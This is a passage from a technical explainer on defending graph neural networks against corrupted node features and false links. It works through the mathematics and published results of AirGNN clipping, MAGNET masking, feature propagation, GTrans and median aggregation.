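$$\|X-X_{\text{in}}\|_{21} = \sum_i \|X_i-(X_{\text{in}})_i\|_2.$$

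A correction of 9 now costs nine times as much as a correction of 1, instead of 81 times as much. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \lambda\|X-X_{\text{in}}\|_{21} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top(I-\hat{A})X\big),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between staying close to the input and being smooth. With $\lambda=0$, the method reduces to APPNP without a residual connection.

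The two terms pull a node in opposite directions. The smoothing term pulls it towards its neighbourhood average with a strength of $2(1-\lambda)$ times its distance from that average. A squared penalty would pull back harder the further the node had moved from its input, but the unsquared penalty pulls back with the constant strength $\lambda$. The two forces balance at a distance of

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}$$

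from the average. A node whose input lies closer than this does not move at all, and a node further out moves in to exactly this distance.

Image restoration had already used this behaviour. Nikolova (2003), in *Minimization of Cost-Functions with Non-smooth Data-Fidelity Terms to Clean Impulsive Noise*, combined an unsquared penalty on changes to the data with a term that favours smoothness. The solutions fitted the uncorrupted samples exactly and smoothed the outliers.

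### One round of AirGNN

Like APPNP, AirGNN first passes each node's raw features through a two-layer MLP. The output $X_{\text{in}}$ contains one score per class, so on Cora each node has seven scores instead of 1,433 word features. AirGNN smooths and clips these scores rather than the raw features.

Ordinary gradient descent does not suit the new objective, because the unsquared penalty has a sharp corner where output and input are equal. Liu and colleagues use proximal gradient descent, which alternates between a gradient step on the smooth term and an exact solution of a small problem that contains the other term. The gradient step is

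$$Y^k = X^k - 2\gamma(1-\lambda)(I-\hat{A})X^k.$$

With the step size $\gamma = 1/(2(1-\lambda))$, which they use in all their experiments, this simplifies to $Y^k=\hat{A}X^k$, the aggregation step of a GCN. The second step, known as the proximal step, looks for a compromise between $Y^k$ and the input:

$$X^{k+1} = \arg\min_X\ \lambda\|X-X_{\text{in}}\|_{21} + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|X-Y^k\|_F^2.$$

This problem splits into a separate one for each node, and each has an exact solution:

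$$X_i^{k+1} = (1-\beta_i)(X_{\text{in}})_i + \beta_i Y_i^k, \qquad \beta_i = \max\!\left(1-\frac{\gamma\lambda}{\|Y_i^k-(X_{\text{in}})_i\|_2},\ 0\right).$$

The node score $\beta_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the residual connection has weight $1-\beta_i$. When a node's input is far from its neighbourhood average, $\beta_i$ is close to 1 and the average dominates. When the two are close, $\beta_i$ is 0 and the node keeps its input.

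Liu and colleagues proved that these rounds converge to the optimum of the objective. A smaller step size slows convergence but leads to the same result. Computing the scores adds little to the running time, because that work scales with the number of nodes, while averaging scales with the number of links, which is usually much larger.

### Why the adaptive residual is clipping

A short calculation turns this update into the clipping rule. Write $r=\gamma\lambda$ for the threshold in $\beta_i$, and $D_i=(X_{\text{in}})_i-Y_i$ for the node's deviation from its neighbourhood average. Collecting the terms of the update around $Y_i$ instead of the input gives

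$$X_i = Y_i + (1-\beta_i)D_i.$$

The definition of $\beta_i$ gives $1-\beta_i=\min(1,\ r/\|D_i\|_2)$. Substituting this in, the update becomes

$$X_i = Y_i + \min\!\left(1,\frac{r}{\|D_i\|_2}\right)D_i = Y_i + \text{clip}\big((X_{\text{in}})_i-Y_i,\ \gamma\lambda\big).$$

AirGNN's adaptive residual is therefore norm clipping around the neighbourhood average, with radius $\gamma\lambda$. With the standard step size, this radius equals $\lambda/(2(1-\lambda))$, the distance at which the two pulls balance. Parikh and Boyd show in *Proximal Algorithms* that the proximal step for any norm subtracts from a vector its projection onto a ball. AirGNN uses the Euclidean norm, for which that projection is clipping.

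The identity also limits how much a corrupt node can change its own prediction. The node's final scores differ from its neighbourhood average by at most $r$, so its own input can directly change the gap between any two class scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$. If the average favours the right class by more than that, no input at the node can directly make the prediction wrong. The input still has some indirect influence, because the average includes the node's own vector from the previous round and the vectors of neighbours whose own averages included it.

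### Case A with a radius of 0.5

With $\lambda=0.5$, the standard step size is $\gamma=1$ and the radius is 0.5. Suppose that $v$ starts at 10, that its five neighbours keep their clean values, and that all six nodes have equal weights in the average. The first average is 2.5, and clipping puts $v$ at 3.0. The second average is $(3.0+5.0)/6=1.33$, which puts $v$ at 1.83. The next two rounds give 1.64 and 1.61, and $v$ settles where

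$$v = \frac{v+5.0}{6} + 0.5, \qquad \text{so } v = 1.6.$$

This is slightly further from the neighbours than the radius, because including $v$ raises the average to 1.1. For a clean value of 1.3, the average is $(1.3+5.0)/6=1.05$. The distance of 0.25 is within the radius, so the value is unchanged.

The table shows where $v$ settles for three different inputs if the neighbours keep their values.

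| Input at $v$ | Plain averaging | APPNP, $\alpha=0.1$ | Clipping, radius 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 12.65 | 1.60 |

Clipping is the only one of the three that preserves the genuine difference at 1.3 and also limits the damage from an input of 100. But it doesn't correct errors within the radius, so a corrupt value of 1.6 would pass through unchanged.

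In a real graph the neighbours' features change too. If the five neighbours have no other links, $v$ still ends at 1.6 and all five return exactly to their clean values, whereas APPNP leaves $v$ at 4.81. But this recovery takes more than 20 rounds, because the first round moves the neighbour at 1.0 up to 5.0 and each later round can undo only a little of that change. AirGNN normally runs for ten rounds, which would leave $v$ at 3.6 and that neighbour at 2.8.

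### Results with random features

Liu and colleagues trained AirGNN and four other GNNs (GCN, GAT, APPNP and GCNII) on clean data and corrupted the features afterwards, so the tests measure evasion. In one set of tests, they replaced the features of 1% to 30% of the test nodes with standard Gaussian noise and averaged the results over ten random choices of nodes. They used eight datasets: the three citation networks, two networks of co-authors, two of products that customers buy together, and ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers. On corrupted nodes, AirGNN was the most accurate of the five models on all eight datasets, although its accuracy fell quickly at very high corruption rates. On normal nodes, it was usually about as accurate as the others or better.

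APPNP without its residual connection is the most informative comparison, because it also discards most of a corrupt input. *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* reports the figures for Cora, given here as percentage accuracy.

| Model | Corrupted nodes, 5% noisy | Normal nodes, 5% noisy | Corrupted nodes, 10% noisy | Normal nodes, 10% noisy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| APPNP | 16.7 | 77.3 | 17.0 | 71.2 |
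| APPNP without residual | 46.9 | 76.1 | 44.2 | 70.9 |
| AirGNN | 47.4 | 79.1 | 43.3 | 74.1 |

On corrupted nodes, AirGNN did no better than removing the residual connection. The differences of about one point are much smaller than the two models' standard deviations, which range from 3.5 to 6.2 points. But AirGNN avoided the usual loss of accuracy on normal nodes, where it gained about three points. Ordinary APPNP did little better on corrupted nodes than guessing among seven classes, which would be right 14% of the time.

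The repair is also far from complete. AirGNN classified 83.9% of Cora's test nodes correctly on clean data, so a corrupted node was still only a little more than half as likely to get the right class. Since 81% of Cora's links join papers of the same class, the neighbours should contain enough information for a better result. The slow recovery in the small example suggests that this is partly because a corrupted node distorts its neighbours' features in the early rounds, and those features are then used to correct it.

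The protection barely affected accuracy on clean data. AirGNN scored 83.9% on Cora, 72.6% on Citeseer and 80.6% on PubMed, against 84.2%, 71.9% and 80.4% for APPNP. It also did better than Robust GCN, an earlier defence, on clean data and under noise.

### Results under a feature attack

To test deliberate changes, Liu and colleagues used Nettack, an attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018. They picked 40 test nodes at random as targets and let the attack change up to 80 features of each. That is a large number for Cora, where a typical paper contains about 18 of the words in the vocabulary. An MLP was the most vulnerable model, as expected, because it relies entirely on the features under attack. AirGNN was the most robust, and its lead over the other GNNs grew with the number of changes allowed. AirGNN also contains an MLP, so the protection must come from the averaging and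 clipping that follow it.

These were transfer attacks. Nettack chooses its changes on a simplified GCN without clipping, and the official code for *AirGNN* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) generates the altered features in one step and tests the saved model on them in another. An adaptive attacker could exploit the clipping rule in at least two ways. It could keep the target's scores within the radius, where clipping leaves them unchanged, or it could alter the features of several neighbours to move the average itself. The experiment tested neither attack, so it shows protection only against large, isolated changes at the target node. With 40 targets, each prediction accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy in a single run.

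An MLP is a weak baseline for feature attacks, although it is a natural one when the attack changes links. For feature attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation instead. This method spreads the known labels along the links and ignores features, so changing the features cannot affect it. A defence that uses the features should at least outperform label propagation under attack. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) still describes advances against feature attacks as limited, and AirGNN remained a point of comparison in *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025).

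Liu and colleagues did not test graphs in which both features and links are corrupt, and they left open how AirGNN performs under heterophily.

### How well the node score separates corrupted nodes

Liu and colleagues propose $\beta$ as an indicator of corrupted nodes and report its average in the last round. In the noise test, 10% of the nodes were corrupted. In the attack test, Nettack changed 80 features at each of the 40 targets.

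| Dataset | Noise: corrupted nodes | Noise: normal nodes | Nettack: corrupted nodes | Nettack: normal nodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.987 | 0.922 |
| Citeseer | 0.988 | 0.807 | 0.930 | 0.689 |
| PubMed | 0.996 | 0.869 | 0.959 | 0.826 |

Corrupted nodes have a higher average $\beta$ in every case, but on Cora the gap is only 0.074 under noise and 0.065 under attack. The gap is small partly because $\beta$ compresses large distances. A node with $\beta = 0.924$ lies about 13 radii from its neighbourhood average, and one with $\beta = 0.998$ lies 500 radii away. The residual weight $1-\beta$ shows the difference more clearly. Normal nodes on Cora keep 7.6% of their input and noisy nodes keep 0.2%, a ratio of almost 40. Under Nettack the ratio is only 6 on Cora and a little over 4 on the other two datasets, so attacked nodes stand out much less than noisy ones.

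The averages do not show how many normal nodes score as high as corrupted ones. An uncorrupted paper that mostly cites work from another field also lies far from its neighbours, and $\beta$ cannot distinguish it from a corrupted one. The small standard deviations given with the averages, such as 0.002 for normal nodes on Cora, measure how much the average varied between runs, not how much individual nodes differ.

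The table also shows that AirGNN clips almost every node. A node inside the radius has a residual weight of 1, so an average weight of 0.076 means that at most 7.6% of Cora's normal nodes are inside it. The clean node that keeps its value of 1.3 in the worked example is therefore a rare case on Cora. Most normal nodes keep a small share of their input, much as they would in APPNP with $\alpha=0.1$. AirGNN differs by sharply reducing that share for extreme nodes, which is consistent with its accuracy being about equal to APPNP's on clean data and much higher on corrupted nodes.

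### Choosing the radius

With the standard step size, $\lambda$ alone determines the radius, which is 0.056 for $\lambda=0.1$, 0.5 for $\lambda=0.5$ and 4.5 for $\lambda=0.9$. The example command for Cora in the official code sets $\lambda$ to 0.5. GreatX, a software library with its own version of the AirGNN layer, defaults to $\lambda=0.1$ and three rounds instead of ten. Tests of AirGNN with those defaults therefore use a radius nine times smaller than in the Cora example, and far less averaging.

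The effect of the radius also depends on the scale of the scores it limits. If the MLP's outputs double, a radius of 0.5 becomes half as large relative to them. Training sets this scale, so the same $\lambda$ can clip strictly on one dataset and loosely on another.

Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on clean validation data. This is fair, since a defender rarely knows in advance what the corruption will look like, but it selects the radius that best preserves useful differences between uncorrupted nodes rather than the one that best removes errors. Accuracy improved when they chose $\lambda$ again on validation data with the same kind of noise as the test data, but a defender could do that only with labelled nodes corrupted in the same way.

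Research on Byzantine computers has run into a similar difficulty. There the best radius balances two errors: a small radius distorts honest messages, and a large one lets false messages through. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) derives the value that minimises a bound on the combined error:

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in S}\omega_i\|z_i\|_2^2},$$

where $S$ is the set of honest neighbours, $\omega_i$ the weight of neighbour $i$, $z_i$ its difference from the receiving node, and $b$ the total weight of the dishonest neighbours. If dishonest neighbours have 10% of the weight and every honest one is at distance 1, the best radius is $\sqrt{0.9/0.1}=3$. If they have 50%, it falls to 1. Computing it requires knowing exactly which neighbours are honest, and a defender with that knowledge could simply ignore the others. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) adds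 that the method is very sensitive to the radius and that the effect of clipping too little is unclear.

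## Finding and repairing single corrupted feature values

AirGNN's node score applies to a node's whole input. This suits a node whose features are all noise, but many errors affect only a few entries. Suppose someone adds three false words to a paper in Cora. The other 1,430 entries in its vector are still correct, including those for the words that reveal its subject. Pulling the whole vector towards the neighbours' average weakens those words along with the false ones, while leaving the vector alone keeps all three errors.

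The alternative has two stages. The defence first flags the suspect entries, then re-estimates those entries and keeps the rest. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Representation Learning for Local Corruption Recovery*, built a method of this kind called MAGNET. It treats the observed features as a sum of three parts:

$$X = X^{*} + E_1 + E_2.$$

$X^{*}$ contains the true features. $E_1$ is noise that can affect any entry and averages to zero. $E_2$ contains the outliers, which are large errors in a few entries, and is zero elsewhere. Ordinary smoothing reduces $E_1$ but spreads $E_2$ to neighbouring nodes.

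### Flagging entries with an autoencoder

MAGNET looks for the outliers with a graph autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. A GCN turns each node's features and surroundings into a short vector, and a second network tries to rebuild all the features from it. Training minimises the squared difference between the input $X$ and the reconstruction $X'$. The short vector has little room for detail, so the reconstruction mostly contains patterns that are common in the graph. An isolated error fits no such pattern and comes back with a large reconstruction error. MAGNET compares this error with a threshold $\tau$, entry by entry:

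$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |X_{ij}-X'_{ij}| > \tau \quad \text{(suspect)},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise (trusted)}.\end{cases}$$

The matrix $M$ is called the mask. With $\tau=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, a word present in a paper but with a reconstructed value of 0.05 is suspect, while an absent word with a reconstructed value of 0.03 is trusted. But a genuine word with a reconstructed value of 0.6 is also suspect, so a low threshold can flag many correct words.

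The autoencoder needs no examples of corruption and trains directly on the damaged data. This works only if errors are rare. If the same false word appears throughout a region of the graph, the autoencoder can learn it as a normal pattern.

### Re-estimating the flagged entries

The repaired features $U$ minimise

$$\|\nu\,\mathcal{W}U\|_{p} + \tfrac{1}{2}\|M\odot(U-X)\|_q^q,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The second term keeps $U$ close to the input, but only at trusted entries, because $M$ is zero at the others. The first term favours smooth features, using a framelet transform $\mathcal{W}$. A framelet transform splits the values on a graph into a smooth part, which holds the broad trend, and several sets of coefficients that hold local detail at different scales. Its filters work on the graph frequencies described earlier, and together they keep enough information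 to rebuild the original values.

The weights $\nu$ are zero for the smooth part, so the penalty applies only to detail. With $p=1$, it adds up the absolute values of the detail coefficients. Like AirGNN's unsquared penalty, it penalizes a few large values less heavily than a squared penalty would, so it removes small fluctuations but can preserve a sharp boundary between two groups of nodes. Zhou and colleagues also give more weight to errors at nodes with many links.

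The solver is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones and solves them in turn. MAGNET runs 15 rounds, each with three main steps:

1. **Shrink the detail.** Soft-thresholding moves every detail coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount $\alpha$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that:

$$S_\alpha(x) = \text{sign}(x)\max(|x|-\alpha,\ 0).$$

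With $\alpha=0.5$, soft-thresholding turns a coefficient of 3 into 2.5 and one of 0.3 into 0. Clipping 3 at the same radius would keep 0.5 and remove 2.5, so soft-thresholding keeps exactly the part that clipping removes.

2. **Update the features.** Let $R$ be the features rebuilt from the shrunken coefficients, including a correction from earlier rounds. For $q=2$, the new value of each entry is

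$$U_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}X_{ij}+\gamma R_{ij}}{M_{ij}+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Suppose that the observed value is 10, the rebuilt value is 1 and $\gamma=1$. A trusted entry becomes 5.5, halfway between the two. A suspect entry becomes 1, because its observed value drops out of the formula.

3. **Update the correction.** The correction changes according to the remaining disagreement between the features and the shrunken coefficients, which pushes the two towards agreement.

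MAGNET then passes the repaired features to an ordinary two-layer GCN.

### Accuracy after swapping features

Zhou and colleagues corrupted the data before training, so they tested the defence against poisoning. For each target node, they drew 100 other nodes at random (500 in the larger graphs), picked the one whose features differed most from the target's, and copied its features over the target's. This replaces a whole vector, although the method is meant to repair single entries. But in Cora, feature vectors are almost all zeros, so copying one over another typically changes only a few dozen of the 1,433 entries.

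The table shows accuracy in per cent on five homophilous graphs, averaged over ten runs. Coauthor-CS links researchers who have written papers together, and Wiki-CS links Wikipedia articles. ElasticGNN combines squared and unsquared penalties on differences between neighbours.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Coauthor-CS | Wiki-CS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCN, clean data | 81.3 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 90.2 | 77.6 |
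| GCN | 69.1 | 57.6 | 67.7 | 82.4 | 65.4 |
| APPNP | 68.5 | 60.0 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 56.5 |
| ElasticGNN | 77.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 64.2 |
| AirGNN | 76.2 | 62.1 | 74.7 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| MAGNET, every entry trusted | 75.9 | 59.2 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 70.8 |
| MAGNET, learned mask | 79.1 | 64.8 | 75.4 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| MAGNET, perfect mask | 78.5 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 89.2 | 75.5 |

With its learned mask, MAGNET was more accurate than the other defences on all five graphs. Its lead over the next best ranged from 0.2 points on Citeseer to 6.3 on Coauthor-CS. Part of the gain came from the framelet smoothing, which alone raised accuracy by 6.8 points over the GCN on Cora. The mask added another 3.2. On Citeseer, the smoothing added 1.6 points and the mask 5.6.

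MAGNET's lead was smaller under an attack that used gradients from a stand-in GCN to choose its feature changes. MAGNET scored 79.0% on Cora and 78.6% on PubMed, compared with 78.9% and 78.6% for AirGNN. ElasticGNN scored slightly higher than both on Cora, at 79.3%.

### Errors in finding and errors in repairing

The perfect mask marks exactly the entries that the swap changed. No real defender has this information, but using the mask separates two sources of error. The accuracy still lost with the perfect mask comes from the repair, and any further loss with the learned mask comes from flagging the wrong entries. This split is approximate because the clean baseline is a GCN rather than MAGNET.

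On Coauthor-CS, accuracy with the learned mask was 3.7 points below the clean level, and a perfect mask would have recovered 2.7 of those points. Detection errors also caused most of the loss on Wiki-CS (3.1 of 5.2 points) and just over half on Citeseer (3.8 of 7.0). On PubMed, the perfect mask recovered only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the remaining loss came from the repair.

On Cora, the learned mask appears to beat the perfect one, which is odd. Its score there is 79.1%, but when Zhou and colleagues compare different values of $p$ and $q$, their best result for the learned mask on Cora is 76.8%. With that lower score, the perfect mask would be ahead, as expected, and MAGNET's lead over AirGNN would shrink from 2.9 points to 0.6. AirGNN's standard deviation in this test was 3.75 points.

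Even with the perfect mask, accuracy on Cora remained 2.8 points below its clean level. Cora's features are all 0 or 1, so flipping the flagged entries would restore the original data exactly. MAGNET instead estimates those entries from the rest of the graph and also smooths the trusted ones.

The learned mask caught about 60% of the corrupted entries on Cora, but a rule that flagged every word present in every paper should catch more than half. A swap leaves some words wrongly present and others wrongly absent. Swaps pick the most different candidate, which favours papers with long word lists, so most of the errors should be words wrongly present, and the rule would catch all of those. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how many correct entries the mask flagged.

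The best penalty also depends on the quality of the mask. With the learned mask on Cora, a squared penalty on changes to trusted entries ($q=2$) gave 76.8% and an unsquared one ($q=1$) gave 72.8%. With the perfect mask, the unsquared penalty was slightly better. A likely reason is that an unsquared penalty can hold trusted entries exactly at their observed values, which helps only if those values are right. On Wiki-CS, however, the unsquared penalty was better by 12 points even with the learned mask.

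### Treating suspect entries as missing

Once a defence has flagged the suspect entries, a simpler repair is to delete them and fill the gaps from the graph. Rossi, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature Propagation in Learning on Graphs*, introduced a method for missing features that can do this. Feature propagation handles each feature separately and repeats two operations:

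1. Replace every node's value with a weighted sum of its neighbours' values.
2. Reset all known values to what they were.

The weights come from $\bar A = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, the GCN's matrix without self-loops. A node with a missing value therefore takes its estimate entirely from its neighbours. The process settles when every missing value equals the weighted sum of the values around it, a state known as harmonic. If $x_k$ contains the known values and $x_u$ the unknown ones, this means

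$$x_u = \bar A_{uu}x_u + \bar A_{uk}x_k, \qquad \text{so}\qquad x_u = (I-\bar A_{uu})^{-1}\bar A_{uk}x_k,$$

where $\bar A_{uu}$ contains the weights between unknown nodes and $\bar A_{uk}$ the weights from known nodes to unknown ones. This solution minimises the same kind of smoothness penalty as Laplacian smoothing, but with the known values held fixed. Inverting the matrix is too slow for large graphs, so Rossi and colleagues use the repeated steps, which they proved converge to the same answer from any starting values. In their experiments, 40 rounds were enough.

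For example, suppose two linked nodes have missing values and each has one other neighbour. These two outer neighbours have known values of 1 and 4. If all four nodes have degree 2, every weight is 1/2. Starting from zero, the missing values become 0.5 and 2 after one round, 1.5 and 2.25 after two, and eventually settle at 2 and 3. Because the known values stay fixed, the four values rise evenly from 1 to 4 instead of converging to a single number. Feature propagation therefore avoids oversmoothing however many rounds it runs.

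In case A, flagging $v$'s value of 10 and filling in the missing value gives exactly 1.0 if all the nodes have the same degree, whereas clipping with a radius of 0.5 left $v$ at 1.6. The five neighbours also keep their correct values throughout, unlike in AirGNN's early rounds.

An undetected error does more lasting harm. If $v$'s value is missing and the neighbour's value of 1.2 has been corrupted to 10 without being flagged, the method sets $v$'s value to 2.76. More rounds do not help, because the method resets the neighbour's value to 10 each time.

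### How much a wrong flag costs

Deleting correct entries does little damage on the usual benchmarks. Rossi and colleagues removed entries at random, filled the gaps by feature propagation and trained a GCN on the result. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | All features | 50% missing | 90% missing | 99% missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 80.4 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 78.2 |
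| Citeseer | 67.5 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.3 |
| Average of seven datasets | 79.1 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

A defender of such a graph can reasonably flag too many entries rather than too few, since a missed error may do more harm than the loss of a correct entry. But these tests depend little on the features. With 99% of entries missing on Cora, label propagation, which ignores features, reached 74.7% accuracy. On Citeseer, a GCN that used only the nodes' positions in the graph reached 65.9%, slightly more than feature propagation. On artificial graphs with no homophily, where links often join unlike nodes, feature propagation did only slightly better than filling the gaps with zeros.

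These tests correspond to a perfect mask, because the location of every gap is known. *RHEA* (2026) is closer to the real problem. It groups nodes that have several kinds of data, such as text and images, and rates the reliability of each kind separately. It replaces data with the neighbours' average only where the rating is poor. In tests on four datasets, its ratings separated corrupted from clean nodes with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, meaning that a random corrupted node had a worse rating than a random clean node 96% to 98% of the time. Yet repair improved the grouping less, and less consistently, for corrupted data than for missing data. Missing data always triggered a repair, while milder corruption stayed below the threshold and was not repaired.

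Keeping a node's intact values also matters. In a link prediction test, *Oldie but Goodie* (2025) compared scattered missing values with cases where some nodes had no features at all. Feature propagation lost accuracy faster when whole nodes were blank, which supports flagging individual entries rather than whole nodes.

### Gaps that follow a pattern

Entries rarely go missing or become corrupt completely at random. For example, a patient may leave out their weight because it is high. The gap then contains information about the missing value, and filling it with a typical value discards that information. Ferrini and colleagues tested a simple remedy that fills the gaps with zeros and gives the GNN a mask of the missing entries as extra input, so that it can learn what a gap indicates.

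Each score, from 0 to 1, summarises accuracy across a range of missing rates. On a network of electrical sensors where high readings were more likely to be missing, the mask method scored 0.81 and feature propagation 0.63. Filling each gap with the feature's overall mean scored 0.67, so using the graph to fill gaps brought no benefit there. On a graph of patients, the mask method and feature propagation tied at 0.80. The mask method also did best when the pattern of gaps changed between training and testing. However, it is limited as a defence against evasion because, if the training data are clean, the mask gives the GNN no examples of corruption to learn from.

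Whether a value is missing can also depend on the node's neighbours. In *Drop the mask! GAMM*, Serrano, Jeudy and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who withhold their salary because of what their friends earn. They removed 20% of entries and compared gaps that depended on the neighbours' hidden values with gaps that depended on the node's own. Feature propagation's average error was 69% higher on Cora and 73% higher on Citeseer when the gaps depended on the neighbours. Filling in the overall mean also became 51% less accurate on Citeseer, so diffusion explains only part of the increase. These figures measure reconstruction error, and a classifier may tolerate much of it. *When Missingness Follows the Graph* (2026) also looks for alternatives to feature propagation for such gaps.

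### Repairing the graph at test time

GTrans repairs features without flagging any first. In *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) leave the trained GNN unchanged and use gradient descent to adjust its input. They add a correction $\Delta_X$ to the features and can also delete some links.

This requires a measure of improvement that does not use the test nodes' labels. GTrans makes a copy of the graph with half of its links removed at random and another with its features shuffled among the nodes. It then minimises

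$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_i \big(1-\cos(\hat z_i, z_i)\big) - \sum_i\big(1-\cos(\tilde z_i, z_i)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the GNN's internal vector for node $i$, $\hat z_i$ is its vector in the copy with fewer links, and $\tilde z_i$ is its vector in the shuffled copy. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Good features should therefore give a node much the same vector when some links disappear, but a different one when its features come from elsewhere.

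Jin and colleagues repeated AirGNN's random-feature test, replacing the features of 10% to 40% of the test nodes with Gaussian noise after training. Because the training nodes were in the same graph, GTrans could also use their labels, adjusting the features until the GNN classified the training nodes correctly again. An ordinary GCN with GTrans did about as well as AirGNN or better on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. As in the original test, AirGNN did better with a $\lambda$ chosen after the corruption.

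The table shows the GCN's accuracy on the corrupted nodes, in per cent, when 30% of test nodes were noisy.

| Dataset | No repair | $\mathcal{L}_s$ only | Training labels only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 15.8 | 35.4 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Citeseer | 17.3 | 32.9 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| PubMed | 36.5 | 56.8 | 60.2 | 67.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 31.5 | 35.2 | 57.5 | 57.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the training labels. Noise at a test node also disturbs the predictions for labelled nodes nearby, so correcting those predictions reduces the noise. In a two-layer GCN, this works only for nodes within two links of a labelled one. On a new graph without labels, GTrans would have to rely on $\mathcal{L}_s$, which recovered much less on its own.

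Nearly all the improvement came from changing the features. On Cora, feature changes alone raised accuracy on corrupted nodes to 64.2%, while deleting links alone left it at 15.7%. The repaired features also worked in other models. With 30% of Cora's test nodes noisy, a GCN reached 67.4% accuracy over all test nodes on the graph that GTrans had repaired for it, and AirGNN reached 72.7% on the graph repaired for AirGNN. A defender can therefore combine repair with clipping.

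## Replacing the average with a median or medoid

Clipping and repair help mainly when a node's own features are wrong. A corrupt neighbour or a false link can still cause a node with correct features to be misclassified. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and tried every possible change to a single link of each node. Adding one link was enough to change the prediction for 79.6% of the nodes, and deleting one was enough for 14.3%. On Citeseer, the figures were 84.7% and 13.8%. One Cora paper's predicted class changed after a single added link, even though the paper had 12 links and every node within two links of it belonged to its own class.

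An added link can bring a value into the average that is very different from the others, while a deleted link only removes a value that belonged there. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the weakness to the average and replace it with statistics that a few extreme values cannot change much.

### The breakdown point

Robust statistics measures this kind of resistance with the breakdown point. Suppose that a function $t$ combines $n$ vectors and that an attacker can replace $m$ of them with anything at all. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction $m/n$ that lets the attacker move the result arbitrarily far:

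$$\epsilon^*(t,X) = \min_{1\le m\le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X_m}\|t(X)-t(\tilde X_m)\| = \infty\right\},$$

where $\tilde X_m$ is the data after $m$ replacements.

Replacing one value can move the mean arbitrarily far, because changing one of $n$ values by $\delta$ moves the mean by $\delta/n$, and $\delta$ has no limit. The mean's breakdown point is therefore $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

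The median is the middle value of a sorted list, or the average of the middle two. As long as most values are clean, the median stays within their range, however extreme the others are. Its breakdown point is $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, which approaches one half. No reasonable estimator does better, because once half the values are corrupt, there is no way to tell from the data which half is clean.

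A false link adds a vector without replacing a clean one. A node with $d$ neighbours still has $d+1$ clean vectors, including its own, so a median withstands up to $d$ false links. For a node with one neighbour, the median withstands one false link but not two.

Real feature vectors are not infinitely far apart, so the breakdown point describes a worst case that no attacker can fully reach. But an average can fail long before that worst case. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) plots the vectors that one node received during an attack with false links. When about a quarter of them were false, the average lay outside the region spanned by the clean ones.

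### The median, the trimmed mean and the medoid

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each feature separately. The trimmed mean also handles each feature separately. It sorts the values, discards a fraction $\alpha$ at each end and averages the rest:

$$a = \frac{1}{n-2\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\sum_{i=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor+1}^{n-\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor} x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. Its breakdown point is $(\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor+1)/n$, because the attacker needs one more extreme value than the trimming removes.

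In case B, node $v$ has the correct value 1.0 and its neighbours have the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The mean of all six values is 2.47. The median is 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping the lowest and highest values.

Chen and colleagues put both functions into a two-layer GCN. After training, they attacked 1,000 test nodes with Nettack, which added or deleted one to five links at each target. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Accuracies under attack are averages over the five attack sizes, weighted towards the larger attacks.

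| Dataset | GCN, clean | Median, clean | GCN, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked | Median, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 86.6 | 87.0 | 13.7 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Cora-ML | 86.0 | 86.1 | 19.7 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| Citeseer | 71.2 | 72.4 | 13.2 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| PubMed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 7.6 | 25.3 | 24.7 |

The median did not reduce accuracy on clean data and roughly doubled or tripled it under attack, but most of the targets were still misclassified. This is expected from the median's breakdown point, because a typical Cora paper has about four neighbours, so five false links match or outnumber its clean vectors. The median and the trimmed mean score almost the same because Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.45, which makes the two functions identical for up to ten values, and most nodes in these graphs have no more than that.

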